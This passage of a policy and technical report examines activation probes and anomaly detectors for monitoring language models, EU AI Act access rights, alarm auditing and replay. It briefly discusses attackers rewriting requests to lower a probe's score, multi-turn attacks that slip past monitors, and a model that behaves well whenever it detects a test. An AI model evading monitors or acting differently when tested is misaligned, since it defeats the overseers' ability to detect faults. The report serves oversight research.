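| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which gives some tokens more weight | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| New probe, highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify requests | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first two probes failed to detect the attack amid the surrounding code. Taking the highest running average solved that problem but caused far too many false alarms. The new probe achieved a workable balance between missed attacks and false alarms, although the researchers had trained it only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also gave good results, but it raised the training cost 22-fold.

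Besides long prompts, the new probe had difficulty with attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation. It missed 26% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. No single monitor was best on every kind of data. A provider's report that its probe works would therefore mean little unless it listed the test conditions.

The researchers then combined the two kinds of monitor in a cascade, where the probe decides the clear cases and a language model decides the rest. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled about 8% of cases, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either monitor alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The error margins are wide, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

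The paper describes Google's deployment of probes in Gemini as successful. It shows that a large company can run activation monitoring in a product at an acceptable cost, which helps in judging whether such monitoring is practicable. It is weaker evidence of how many real attacks the probes catch, because its error rates come from prepared test sets, some of which contain real user requests.

Kramár and colleagues cite Anthropic research that found probes promising and cost-effective for detecting misuse, including a 2026 paper that used activations from every layer of the model. OpenAI's internal monitoring for misalignment also begins with activation probes.

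### The gap between probes and anomaly detectors

Each of these probes is trained to detect a category that someone chose in advance. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that developers therefore have to decide which concepts to monitor and collect training data for each one, and may overlook one that matters.

A probe for a related category isn't a reliable substitute. Johnston and colleagues trained one to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, then used it to look for Bob cases in Mistral. Its AUROC was 0.91 on city populations, where Bob's errors resemble misconceptions, but 0.41 on addition. They took the idea from earlier probes that did well at detecting models with hidden triggers.

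None of the studies by EleutherAI, Johnston and colleagues, or Keenan and colleagues validated an anomaly detector on a frontier model in live use. The largest language models they tested had eight billion weights, and in all of the language-model tests the researchers had planted the fault themselves. Keenan and colleagues leave performance on larger models to future work. A company may have tested such a detector privately, but unpublished results don't help a provider or a regulator decide whether to rely on the method.

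Attackers can evade both probes and anomaly detectors. For ordinary faults that nobody is trying to hide, uneven results across tasks are the bigger problem. Johnston and colleagues think simple anomaly detectors may work as weak detectors in general and may be useful where the stakes are low. For high-stakes uses, they call for better methods and tests that more closely resemble the intended task.

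Recruitment is a high-risk use under the AI Act, but the CV company would use its detector only to choose CVs for paired tests, and it could also test a random sample. If the detector did no better than chance, the company would waste time on false alarms but could still rely on the random sample. A frontier developer that relied on the same detector to rule out loss of control would have no comparable fallback, and the published results give it little reason to trust the detector.

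## Who has access to a model's activations

Researchers who test activation anomaly detectors run the models on their own machines, so they can read any activation. Many companies with a legal duty to monitor their systems can't read the activations. Article 72 places this duty on the company that sells the high-risk system, and that company often uses a developer's model through an API that returns only outputs. The developer, which Article 72 doesn't bind, runs the model and so has access to the activations.

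The table lists what each party can read, the provision it can rely on and the detector it could run.

| Party | What it can read | Provision | Possible detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Activations for every request it hosts | None needed | Any |
| Company renting a closed model | Inputs and outputs | Articles 25(4) and 53(1)(b), for help and information | On outputs, or on a second model |
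| Company using open weights | All activations | None needed | Any |
| Employer (deployer) | Decisions, plus activations if it runs the model | Article 26 and its contract | One that the provider supplies |
| External evaluator in a full risk assessment | Activations on its own prompts, "as appropriate" | Code, Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 | Any, but without customers' data |
| External evaluator in post-market monitoring | Answers and chains of thought | Code, Measure 3.5 | On text only |
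| National authority | Documentation, datasets, sometimes source code | Article 74(12) and (13) | Usually none on a rented model |
| AI Office | Weights and internal state, on request | Article 92 and Regulation 2026/1755 | Any, on its own prompts |

### Companies that run the model themselves

A developer that hosts its own model could run any detector, including functional attribution. But cloud companies also offer other developers' models to their customers, as Schnurr (2026) describes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*. The activations are then computed on the cloud company's machines, and the developer may see none of them.

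The developer has the activations but doesn't know what is normal for one customer. Its traffic mixes CVs with computer code and recipes, so a CV that the model passed because of the applicant's college would probably look ordinary by comparison. A useful reference set would consist of CVs that had passed paired tests, and only the CV company has those.

A company that screens CVs with a downloaded open-weight model can read the model's activations. It still has the monitoring duty, because the EU AI Act's exclusion for open-source systems doesn't cover high-risk ones, as Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* notes. If a cloud company runs the open model for it, the CV company can still download the same weights and rerun each month's CVs itself. Running 10,000 CVs through a model with eight billion weights would probably take less than an hour on one data-centre chip. The results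 are valid only if the model version and instructions match those used for the original decisions.

### Companies that rent a closed model

A company that uses a closed API (the interface through which its software sends requests to the developer's model) receives an answer and perhaps some written reasoning. Schnurr notes that such companies typically can't see the logs the model's host keeps, let alone activations.

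The company can still run paired tests and chart its outputs. It could also run a small open model on the same CVs and fit a detector to that model's activations. But as with a guard model, the detector's scores would not reflect how the rented model reached its decisions. If the rented model started to favour a college, the open model's activations would not necessarily change.

CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that the developer and the CV company remain separate providers even when the model comes through an API. The CV company's access to evidence from inside the model therefore depends on what the developer is obliged to give it.

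### What the developer owes its customers

Article 25(4) appears to settle who has access to a model's activations. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to specify, in a written agreement, the "necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" for the provider to comply fully with the Act. The July 2026 amendment extended the wording to suppliers of an "AI model". Those words appear in the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 25* but not in the older version in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25*. The amendment probably changed little, since Schnurr, writing in June, already counted models as components, but a model developer can no longer argue that it supplies nothing the article covers.

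Compliance includes post-market monitoring under Article 72, and "technical access" could include activations. Schnurr's reading also helps the CV company. He thinks a supplier must at least provide relevant information that the customer can't reasonably obtain itself, and a closed model's activations are information of this kind. He also suggests that a request is easier to justify the more the supplier's input shapes the system's risks, and here the rented model makes the decision.

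The word "necessary" is the obstacle. Article 72 doesn't require activation monitoring, so a developer can reply that the company is able to comply without it. The assistance also has to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which detectors with such uneven results haven't reached. Schnurr's own list for Article 72 consists of news about changes, risks, performance limits and security flaws, together with updates and a channel for questions. It contains no internal signals. (Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which his paper appeared, though he alone is responsible for the content.)

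The argument is also somewhat circular. Activations would look more necessary if the company's monitoring plan relied on them, but a company that can't get activations will write a plan without them.

A developer is more likely to agree to a narrower request. Suppose paired tests show that swapping the college on a CV changes some decisions. The company could send the developer those CVs and ask it to examine how the model processes them. This request concerns a known fault and a specific requirement, and the developer doesn't have to build a permanent service. Schnurr lists logs among the things a supplier might share when a provider suspects a risk, and sharing an analysis of activations would go modestly further.

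Even this may depend on which companies have contracts with each other. The CV company might rent a product from a firm that rents the model. Article 25(4) refers only to agreements with the provider of the high-risk system. Schnurr recommends that duties arise only under a direct contract concerning that system, with each supplier then asking the next one up the chain. He concedes that the Act largely does not address those further requests. He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew of such a use and had accepted it. Article 25(4) contains no such opt-out. If regulators adopted his proposal, a developer could avoid the duty by declining recruitment customers, and the CV company would have to find another model.

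None of this helps before 2 December 2027, because the Omnibus postponed Article 25 for recruitment systems.

Article 53(1)(b), which already applies, requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them, so that these companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations and can meet their own obligations. The documentation must at least cover the model's architecture, the formats of its inputs and outputs, and information about its training data. A CV company could learn from it that the model is sensitive to long instructions, but the provision doesn't give the company information about what the model did with a particular CV. If a developer sold an anomaly score, it would have to explain what the score meant, and this documentation would be a sensible place to do so.

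### Returning a score with each answer

A developer doesn't have to hand over activations for its customer to benefit from them. It could compute the score itself and attach it to the answer. The arrangement is hypothetical, but the two companies could set it up like this:

1. The CV company sends 1,000 CVs that passed its paired tests and marks them as trusted.
2. The developer records the model's activations on the last token of each CV and computes the average and covariance matrix.
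3. The CV company sends more trusted CVs and uses the returned scores to set its threshold.
4. The developer returns a score with every later answer.

For a layer with 4,000 activations, the covariance matrix takes up about 64 megabytes per customer, and scoring a CV adds almost no computation to running the model. The developer could delete the individual activations once it had computed the matrix. The CV company would choose what counts as normal, which the developer can't do well, and the developer would keep its model's internals private.

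The customer couldn't check the calculation, although it could insert CVs with a known fault and see whether their scores rose. If the developer replaced the model without warning, every score could suddenly shift. The agreement would need to require notice of such changes, a version label on each score and a period in which the old and new models both ran. Schnurr recommends proactive notice of any update that could affect risk, because the customer may not know to ask.

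If the score came from the detector that the developer uses against misuse, it would also create a security risk, because someone planning a cyberattack could rewrite a request until the score dropped. A detector fitted to one customer's CVs reveals much less, so the developer should keep the two detectors separate.

The Code of Practice allows for such a service. The Future of Life Institute's copy lists "offering tools for other actors to use" among the example safety mitigations in Measure 5.1. But those tools are for systemic risks, and signatories choose their own mitigations, so nobody could use the measure to demand an anomaly score for CV screening. Article 25(4) lets the AI Office publish voluntary model terms for contracts with suppliers. Including a clause on anomaly scores in those terms would probably help companies that use closed APIs more than a dispute over the word "necessary"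 would.

### Employers

Article 26 requires employers, as deployers, to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and, where relevant, to give the provider information for its own monitoring. When the CV company or a developer hosts the model, an employer sees decisions and perhaps explanations, but cannot access the activations to score them.

If an employer runs an open-weight model on its own servers, only the employer can read the model's activations or any other data from its use. The CV company could build the detector into its software and have the employer send back only the scores and the number of alarms, so applicants' data would stay with the employer. But one employer's 1,000 CVs a month make a small reference set, and the CV company would have to help with the paired tests.

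An employer can also become a provider under Article 25(1) if it uses a general chatbot, not sold for recruitment, to screen applicants. The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate, which since the July amendment explicitly includes explaining known failure modes and granting "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". This duty is more specific than anything in Article 25(4), but it mainly concerns assessing the system before use, and the text doesn't specify whether the access extends to internals. The original provider can also avoid the duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. An employer that ignores this warning takes on the monitoring duty of Article 72 but has no right to the original provider's help under Article 25(2).

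### External evaluators before and after release

The Code gives outsiders access to the most capable models at two points, on different terms. The first is before release, when a signatory carries out a full assessment of the model's systemic risks. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams will receive adequate access, including, "as appropriate", access to "model activations, gradients, logits" and chains of thought. (Logits are the raw scores used to select a model's next token.) Appendix 3.5 extends that access to independent external evaluators. A signatory can do without external evaluators if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or if the signatory searches early for qualified evaluators and can't appoint any.

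After release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safety mitigations, and both versions' chains of thought, where they exist. The list doesn't include activations.

Appendix 3.4 covers activations, so their omission from Measure 3.5 looks deliberate. The drafters may have wanted post-market access to reach more people, including academics with modest security, and an ordinary API is easier to open to them. Measure 3.5 also says that signatories may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

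The form of access could determine whether an evaluator can get a model's activations. Measure 3.5 lets a signatory choose between providing an API, access on its premises, its own hardware or the downloadable weights. An evaluator with the weights can compute activations without anyone's permission, and one working on the signatory's premises might be able to. With an API, the evaluator can read only what the signatory chooses to return. Most developers of closed models will presumably choose the API.

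Activations can also become available again later, because Appendix 3.4 applies once more if new information triggers a full reassessment of the model. An evaluator might therefore see activations after something has visibly gone wrong, but not while looking for the first sign of it. This timing is a problem with a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test, since such a model may never trigger the reassessment.

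Still, neither provision gives evaluators the activations from customers' requests. Evaluators could fit a detector on their own prompts and look for tests that the model handles unusually. They would need customers' data or scores from the developer to find out whether the model had changed in real use.

### National authorities

Market surveillance authorities will supervise most CV-screening systems. Article 74(12) gives them full access to the provider's documentation and to the datasets used to train, validate and test the system, if necessary through an API. Under Article 74(13), they can also get the source code on a reasoned request, but only if they need it to assess compliance and have either exhausted tests based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient.

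Neither paragraph mentions weights or activations. An authority might argue that source code includes weights, but the Commission's rules on access to general-purpose models list the two separately. The distinction hardly matters for a rented model. The CV company's source code sends CVs to someone else's computer, so reading it would not give an authority access to the model.

An authority in this position has two ways to reach the developer. In the Act's original wording, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office for help if it can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying general-purpose model. The Office then enforces access to the information and, within 30 days, passes on what it considers relevant. Article 88 reserves supervision of general-purpose models for the Commission, but lets national authorities ask it to use its powers where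 this is necessary and proportionate. An authority could use the first route to ask how the model treats a set of CVs, but it would receive only what the AI Office considered relevant and couldn't run its own detector.

If the model is open-weight, the authority can compute its activations without the developer's help. It can download the weights, obtain the CV company's instructions from the documentation and run the model on test CVs, provided it has staff who know how.

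### The AI Office

The AI Office has the strongest powers of any outside party. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess whether the developer complies with the Act if the documents it has requested are insufficient. The Commission can demand access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and fine a developer that refuses. Before requesting access, the Office can start a structured dialogue about the developer's internal tests and safeguards, in which it could ask whether the developer monitors activations.

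Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission may request a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". It may also request every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and access beyond that. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

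The regulation never uses the word "activations", but it would be hard to interpret the clause on system state as excluding them, since they are the main thing that changes inside a model during an interaction. An evaluator who can modify activations as well as read them could repeat the intervention of Karvonen and Marks. An evaluator who has the weights can compute activations without being given them.

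Other provisions aim to make access usable in practice. The Commission can set minimum speeds. One layer's activations for a single 600-token CV take up about five megabytes, so a slow connection could make a large test impossible. The developer must also ensure that technical or other constraints don't materially impede the evaluation. When a developer shares information in real time, the Commission sets the method and duration. It could perhaps use this rule to receive a running count of alarms, although the rule governs how information is shared and doesn't itself entitle the Commission to any.

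The Office's power to evaluate models has limits that matter for post-market monitoring. A preference for a college at one employer isn't a systemic risk, so in that case the Office could examine the model only to check whether the developer had met its own obligations. An evaluation also examines the model rather than what happens in use, which is what monitoring covers. The Office can run any detector on prompts it writes itself, but the regulation doesn't say that it may read the activations from customers' requests. Access to the hosting infrastructure might make that technically possible, but data protection law would then be a serious constraint.

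The Office also supervises some AI systems directly, including certain systems that a company builds on its own group's model. A new power, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, lets it order "access to, and explanations relating to" these systems, as well as inspections, outside auditors and the retention of data. This power is worded much more broadly than those national authorities have under Article 74, and it could cover a detector and its scores. It may not apply to recruitment systems, because recruitment is listed in Annex III and CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the Office's exclusive competence excludes certain high-risk uses in that annex.

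### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons not to share raw activations. A competitor that collected enough of them could train its own model to reproduce them, copying work that the original model's answers reveal less directly. Each new interface to a model's internals also gives thieves another possible way to steal the model. The Code requires signatories to limit how many people have direct access to unreleased weights and to harden the interfaces to those weights.

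Article 25(5) protects trade secrets and intellectual property, but refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3 of the article. A supplier that refuses a request under paragraph 4 would have to rely on general trade-secret law and on recital 88, which Schnurr cites for the principle that sharing information should not compromise trade secrets or intellectual property. Schnurr suggests sending the most sensitive information to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the customer. For example, an independent laboratory could test the developer's detector and tell customers how well it works. He notes that Article 25(4) provides no stand-alone legal basis for this arrangement, so the companies would have to agree on it in their contract.

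Regulation 2026/1755 requires outside experts involved in AI Office evaluations to maintain confidentiality and security protocols. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months, and the developer can raise concerns about an expert's independence or qualifications. These safeguards are reasonable, but they may shrink an already small pool of experts, since many people who can interpret activations have worked with the companies that develop the models.

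Developers have a stronger objection to the clause that lets the Commission require them to switch off logging of its access. This keeps them from seeing what the evaluators are testing, but the same logs might show that someone was copying the weights. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the draft would also have let the Commission have such logging removed. The final text only lets the Commission have it disabled, and only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Holding the evaluation on the developer's premises, with a third party keeping the logs, would address most of both sides' concerns.

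These objections are convincing against giving thousands of customers a feed of raw activations, but much less so against providing a single score per CV. They are weakest against giving access to the evaluators in the Code. Signatories have already accepted that qualified outsiders may need activations before a model's release, under confidentiality agreements and with suitable security. Giving the same people access under the same conditions a month after release would pose no greater risk to the model's secrets, and they could then compare their results with real use.

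## What makes an alarm auditable

Most outsiders will never read a model's activations, so they depend on what the provider recorded when the alarm sounded. Suppose that in March 2028 the CV company's detector flags an application that the model passed. A reviewer swaps the college on the CV, gets the same decision and closes the alarm. In December, a rejected applicant complains that the system favours certain colleges. By the time the national authority asks what the company did about earlier warnings, the company has replaced the model.

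### The alarm record

The authority can reconstruct the March alarm only if the company kept the details of the case, the detector and the review. The entries in this table are invented.

| Field | Entry | What the authority can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The CV and the complete instructions | Run the case again |
| Output | "Yes" | Know which decision to examine |
| Model version | Hash of the weights, 16-bit precision | Be sure it is testing the same model |
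| Detector version | Mahalanobis distance, release 3.2 | Repeat the calculation |
| Reference-set version | February 2028, 12,000 CVs | Know what counted as normal |
| Layer and token | Layer 16, last token | Find the activations behind the score |
| Score and threshold | 4,630 and 4,420 | Tell a narrow alarm from a clear one |
| Time | 14 March 2028, 10:42 | Connect the alarm with an update or outage |
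| Review | Reviewer's name, decision, test and reasons | Tell a proper check from a guess |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The scores are squared distances, which average about 4,000 on normal CVs when the detector reads 4,000 activations.

The saved input has to include text that the software adds automatically. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the standard template for one Llama model inserts the current date into the instructions. When their tests ran over two days, the date alone made outputs diverge on up to 37.6% of prompts. If the company saved only the CV, it might blame the hardware for a difference caused by the date.

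The record also needs more than a general description of the detector. Kramár and colleagues found that probes varied considerably with the random starting values used in training, so a provider has to keep the fitted probe as well as the method used to train it. For an alarm from their cascade of a probe and a language model, the record must include the two thresholds that separate clear cases from doubtful ones, the language model's prompt and the stage that produced the decision.

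Companies may be tempted to treat the review as a formality. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove human oversight. It calls for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happened. The same evidence would show whether the CV company's reviewer could have stopped the system in March.

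### Replaying an alarm

The authority can recalculate the distance behind an alarm without running the model if the company stored the activations the detector read and the average and covariance matrix of the reference set. This checks the arithmetic, but not whether the activations came from the CV that triggered the alarm. To check that, someone has to run the CV through the same model again.

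The second run will rarely produce exactly the same numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each step rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. A graphics chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip and the software.

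The order of the additions can also depend on other people's requests. A server usually processes several requests in a batch, and the batch size can change how it groups the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a model's calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still produce slightly different numbers for the same request in another batch. The CV company would have to know what else the server was processing at 10:42 to recreate the conditions exactly.

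Small differences can grow when a model writes a long answer, because one changed token affects everything after it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same models with 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always choosing the most likely token. At 16-bit precision, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across these combinations. At 32-bit precision, the variation disappeared on that test and nearly disappeared on others.

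The CV system answers only "yes" or "no", so rounding should change its decision only in very close cases. But rounding can also push the anomaly score across its threshold, which was 9.2 in the earlier example with two activations. If a CV's squared distance is exactly 9.2, errors of 0.01 in each activation, in opposite directions, can raise it to about 9.5. A replay could therefore miss an alarm whose original score was just over the threshold, or raise a new one, without anyone being dishonest.

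One solution is to set a tolerance in advance. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes how a verifier can run trusted cases on all the acceptable combinations of hardware and software, measure how much the results vary, and treat only larger differences as suspicious. The verifier also runs the model on the recorded prompt and answer together instead of generating a new answer, so one changed token can't change the text that follows. This matters most for agents, whose later activations depend on what they wrote earlier.

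A wide tolerance makes it easier to pass off a slightly different configuration as the original. With one model, differences between two types of chip made a small change in sampling settings hard to detect. The company should therefore record which type of chip it used, so the authority can apply a narrower tolerance.

Cooper and colleagues fix the order of the additions instead. Their software gave identical results on three types of Nvidia chip for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's work. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than Yuan and colleagues' 32-bit method. Other parts of the model could still produce different results. A provider would also have to use the software in live operation, because if it were used only for replays, they would match each other but might not match the original alarm.

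A failed replay can help explain an alarm. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault in Anthropic's serving software that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Rerunning the prompts on a correct installation would not reproduce such a fault. If the authority can't reproduce the March score within the tolerance, it should check the company's servers before drawing conclusions about the model.

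### When the model is no longer available

A company that rents a model may not know which version produced the alarm. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud providers may release a new version under the same model name without notice. The CV company doesn't have the weights to compute a hash, so its contract should require a fixed version label. If the developer later withdraws that version, neither the company nor the authority can recompute the activations, even if the rest of the record is complete.

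A company that runs its own model can keep a copy of the weights and software. The weights of an eight-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision take up about 16 gigabytes, so storage space is not a good reason to delete them. A developer of a closed model could keep old versions for authorised replays without offering them to customers, although it would have to protect them from theft for longer.

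### Nine true alarms among ten thousand

Suppose a developer handles 10 million interactions a day, of which 10 are anomalous. Its detector catches 90% of the anomalies and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. These hypothetical error rates are better than most that researchers have measured for anomaly detectors.

The detector raises 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day, so roughly one alarm in 1,100 is true. At ten minutes per alarm, the developer would need about 210 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. The reviewers would probably soon start closing alarms without looking closely.

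If a second stage kept 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 8 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, which two or three people could review. The second stage could be a language model that reads the conversation, or a slower detector such as functional attribution. Keenan and colleagues measured functional attribution at 26 seconds per case on a model with eight billion weights. At that speed, about three chips could process all 10,000 alarms in a day, but it is unknown whether the method would remove 99% of the false ones.

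An auditor who examined only the final alarms would never see the two anomalies that the system missed. One of them never raised an alarm, and the second stage dismissed the other. The auditor should therefore sample from all three groups:

- **Final alarms.** There are only about 108 a day, so the auditor can take a few whole days, replay the alarms and repeat the reviewers' tests.
- **Dismissed alarms.** About 9,900 a day contain roughly one true anomaly. A random sample of 500 has about a 5% chance of including it, so the auditor should also pick cases with very high scores from the first detector.
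- **Interactions without an alarm.** Nearly 10 million contain one anomaly. Some of the sample should be random, and some should come from cases just below the threshold, customer complaints and periods just after an update.

The random sample can help auditors find common faults that the detector overlooks and check that it scored all the traffic, but it can't show that the detector misses few rare anomalies. If an auditor checks 3,000 interactions without an alarm and finds nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident only that the rate of missed anomalies among such interactions is no higher than one in 1,000. The detector could still be missing up to 10,000 anomalies a day. Measuring the miss rate for rare faults requires inserting known cases.

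This sampling requires the developer to log a score for every interaction, including those that raised no alarm. At 200 bytes per interaction, the scores and version numbers take up 2 gigabytes a day. Without these records, an auditor couldn't tell whether the detector was running on a day with no alarms.

The CV company's auditor has an easier job once somebody suspects that the college on a CV affects the model's output. The auditor can swap the college on all 10,000 CVs from one month instead of a sample, because this takes only 10,000 extra runs of the model. But the company must have kept the CVs.

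### Storing activations or recomputing them

A hypothetical model has 80 layers, each of which produces 8,192 numbers per token, stored in 2 bytes each. The activations for one token take 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes. For an interaction of 1,000 tokens, they take about 1.3 gigabytes, compared with about 16 megabytes for a single layer. The table applies these figures to the developer with 10 million interactions a day, assuming 1,000 tokens per interaction and about 4 bytes of text per token.

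| What the developer stores | One interaction | All interactions, per day | 10,000 alarms, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 4 KB | 40 GB | 40 MB |
| One layer, last token | 16 KB | 164 GB | 164 MB |
| One layer, all tokens | 16 MB | 164 TB | 164 GB |
| All layers, all tokens | 1.3 GB | 13 PB | 13 TB |

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) calculate in *TOPLOC* that the last layer's activations in Llama 3.1 70B for 100,000 requests of 4,096 tokens each would take up 6.7 terabytes. They consider this too expensive to store at scale.

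Storing the text and recomputing the activations takes thousands of times less space than storing even one layer for every token. It also lets an auditor examine layers that the original detector didn't read, or try a detector invented later. But it requires a working copy of the model, and the recomputed activations may differ from the originals because of rounding. Stored activations outlast the model and contain exactly what the detector read, but an auditor can't use them to test what the model would have done if the input had named a different college.

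The developer of a Mahalanobis detector that reads only the last token can keep both the text and the 16 kilobytes of activations for every alarm, plus a random sample of other interactions, and recompute anything else while the model is available. A detector that uses every token needs much more storage, so its developer might store full activations only for the 108 alarms that reach a reviewer.

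Ong and colleagues turn the 128 largest activations in the last layer into a fingerprint of 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens. Rounding affects large activations least, so a verifier can rerun the text on another chip and still compare the fingerprints. In their tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision. However, Karvonen and colleagues report that the method's fixed threshold missed smaller changes, such as storing the weights in fewer bits.

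A fingerprint also can't prove that a recorded answer is genuine. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the model and produce a perfect match. A developer could use this method to replace an embarrassing answer with a harmless one. This would be much harder if the developer had to send a hash of each record to an outside party when the alarm sounded. Checking a fingerprint also requires rerunning the model, so it can't be done once the model is no longer available.

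### What companies have to keep

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to post-market monitoring and to identifying risks or substantial modifications. If a provider's monitoring plan includes a detector, it would be hard to argue that its alarms aren't relevant. The article doesn't require the provider to log activations. The article applies to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*.

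The article specifies the contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. These items resemble the time, reference set, input and reviewer in the alarm record, so the CV company could reasonably use the list as a model even though the requirement doesn't apply to it.

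Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. If the company kept logs for only six months, it could have deleted the March alarm in September, three months before the complaint. An authority could object that six months isn't appropriate for recruitment, because applicants rarely discover unfair treatment by a system quickly. The company would be safer keeping alarm records for at least as long as applicants can bring a discrimination claim.

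The Code of Practice, which applies to the model developer, sets longer periods. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep the information they gather on serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. Measure 10.1 requires them to keep documentation on the model, its evaluations and its safety mitigations for at least ten years after release. The required documentation doesn't include the weights, so a signatory could keep all of it and still be unable to replay an alarm from a retired model.

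Neither period clearly covers an alarm that a reviewer closed as false. But according to the tenth recital of the Code, information leading up to an incident may be lost or overwritten before the signatory knows that an incident has occurred. Measure 9.2 requires an incident report to cover the inputs involved and any patterns from post-market monitoring that may be connected to the incident. The developer can't look for such patterns in alarms it has deleted. Keeping the text and last-token activations of 10,000 alarms a day for five years would take less than 400 gigabytes, so privacy is a better reason than cost for deleting them early.

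### Are stored activations personal data?

Activations that the company stores under an application number are personal data, just as the CV is, because the number leads to the applicant. The question is harder if the company deletes the CVs and keeps only the activations. EU data-protection law covers information about people who can be identified by means someone is reasonably likely to use, so whether the activations are still personal data depends on what someone could recover from them.

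If the company has kept the activations for every token, someone with the same model could probably recover the whole text. Because later tokens don't affect earlier activations, they could try every token in the model's vocabulary in the first position, keep the one whose activations match, and move on to the next position. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a 600-token CV, this takes at most 77 million trials, probably less than a day on one data-centre chip.

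The last token's activations alone don't allow this step-by-step search. But someone who already had a person's CV and the original instructions could run them through the model and, if the activations matched, learn that the person had applied. They could also estimate the applicant's race from the activations, using directions like those of Karvonen and Marks. The company should therefore treat these activations as personal data too. The average and covariance matrix of a large reference set reveal much less about any one applicant.

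The text of the Omnibus published by the Council of the EU (2026) states that data-protection law applies to personal data processed under the AI Act, and that law overrides the six-month minimum for keeping logs where the two conflict. The company would therefore need a legal basis for keeping the activations and a date for deleting them.

Article 4a allows providers to use sensitive data such as race to correct bias, but its conditions could hinder an audit. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough to correct the bias. It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It also can't let other parties access the data, with no explicit exception for auditors. An authority could probably use its own legal powers to get access, but a private auditor might have to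 rely on summary results.

The company can reduce the conflict by keeping inferred race out of the alarm record. It could store the application number, score and versions for several years, and encrypt the CV and activations and store them separately for a shorter period. It could also build artificial CVs that reproduce the fault and keep them to replay the bias tests later. An auditor could then confirm, without learning who had applied, that the model had favoured a college.

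### What a distance score explains

When the authority asks why the detector flagged the March CV, the company can only say that the score was 4,630 and the threshold 4,420. A rejected applicant would be right to find this answer inadequate, because it doesn't explain what feature of the CV was unusual, let alone whether that feature affected the decision.

For monitoring, though, the score only needs to show the company where to investigate. The company can then defend its conclusions with the paired test, and anyone can understand a test in which changing the college changes the answer. Recruiters' spot checks work similarly, except that the company picks the CVs at random.

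This defence depends on how thorough the investigation is. The reviewer in March swapped the college and found nothing, but the model might have responded to a line about an alumni network further down the page. The company should therefore distinguish alarms with a confirmed harmless cause from those that remain unexplained. If it files both as false alarms, nobody can tell how often the detector was wrong and how often the reviewer gave up. Unexplained alarms could accumulate where no simple test exists, as with a suspected hidden goal.

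Interpretability tools can help a reviewer decide what to test. The simplest is to split the distance into parts. In the example with two activations, the formula can be rewritten as

D^2 = (a + b)^2 / 3.8 + (a − b)^2 / 0.2

For the point (2, −2), the first part is 0 and the second is 80. If a rises with years of experience and b with seniority, the alarm comes entirely from the mismatch between experience and seniority. With 4,000 activations, the same method ranks 4,000 directions by their contribution, but most of them have no obvious meaning.

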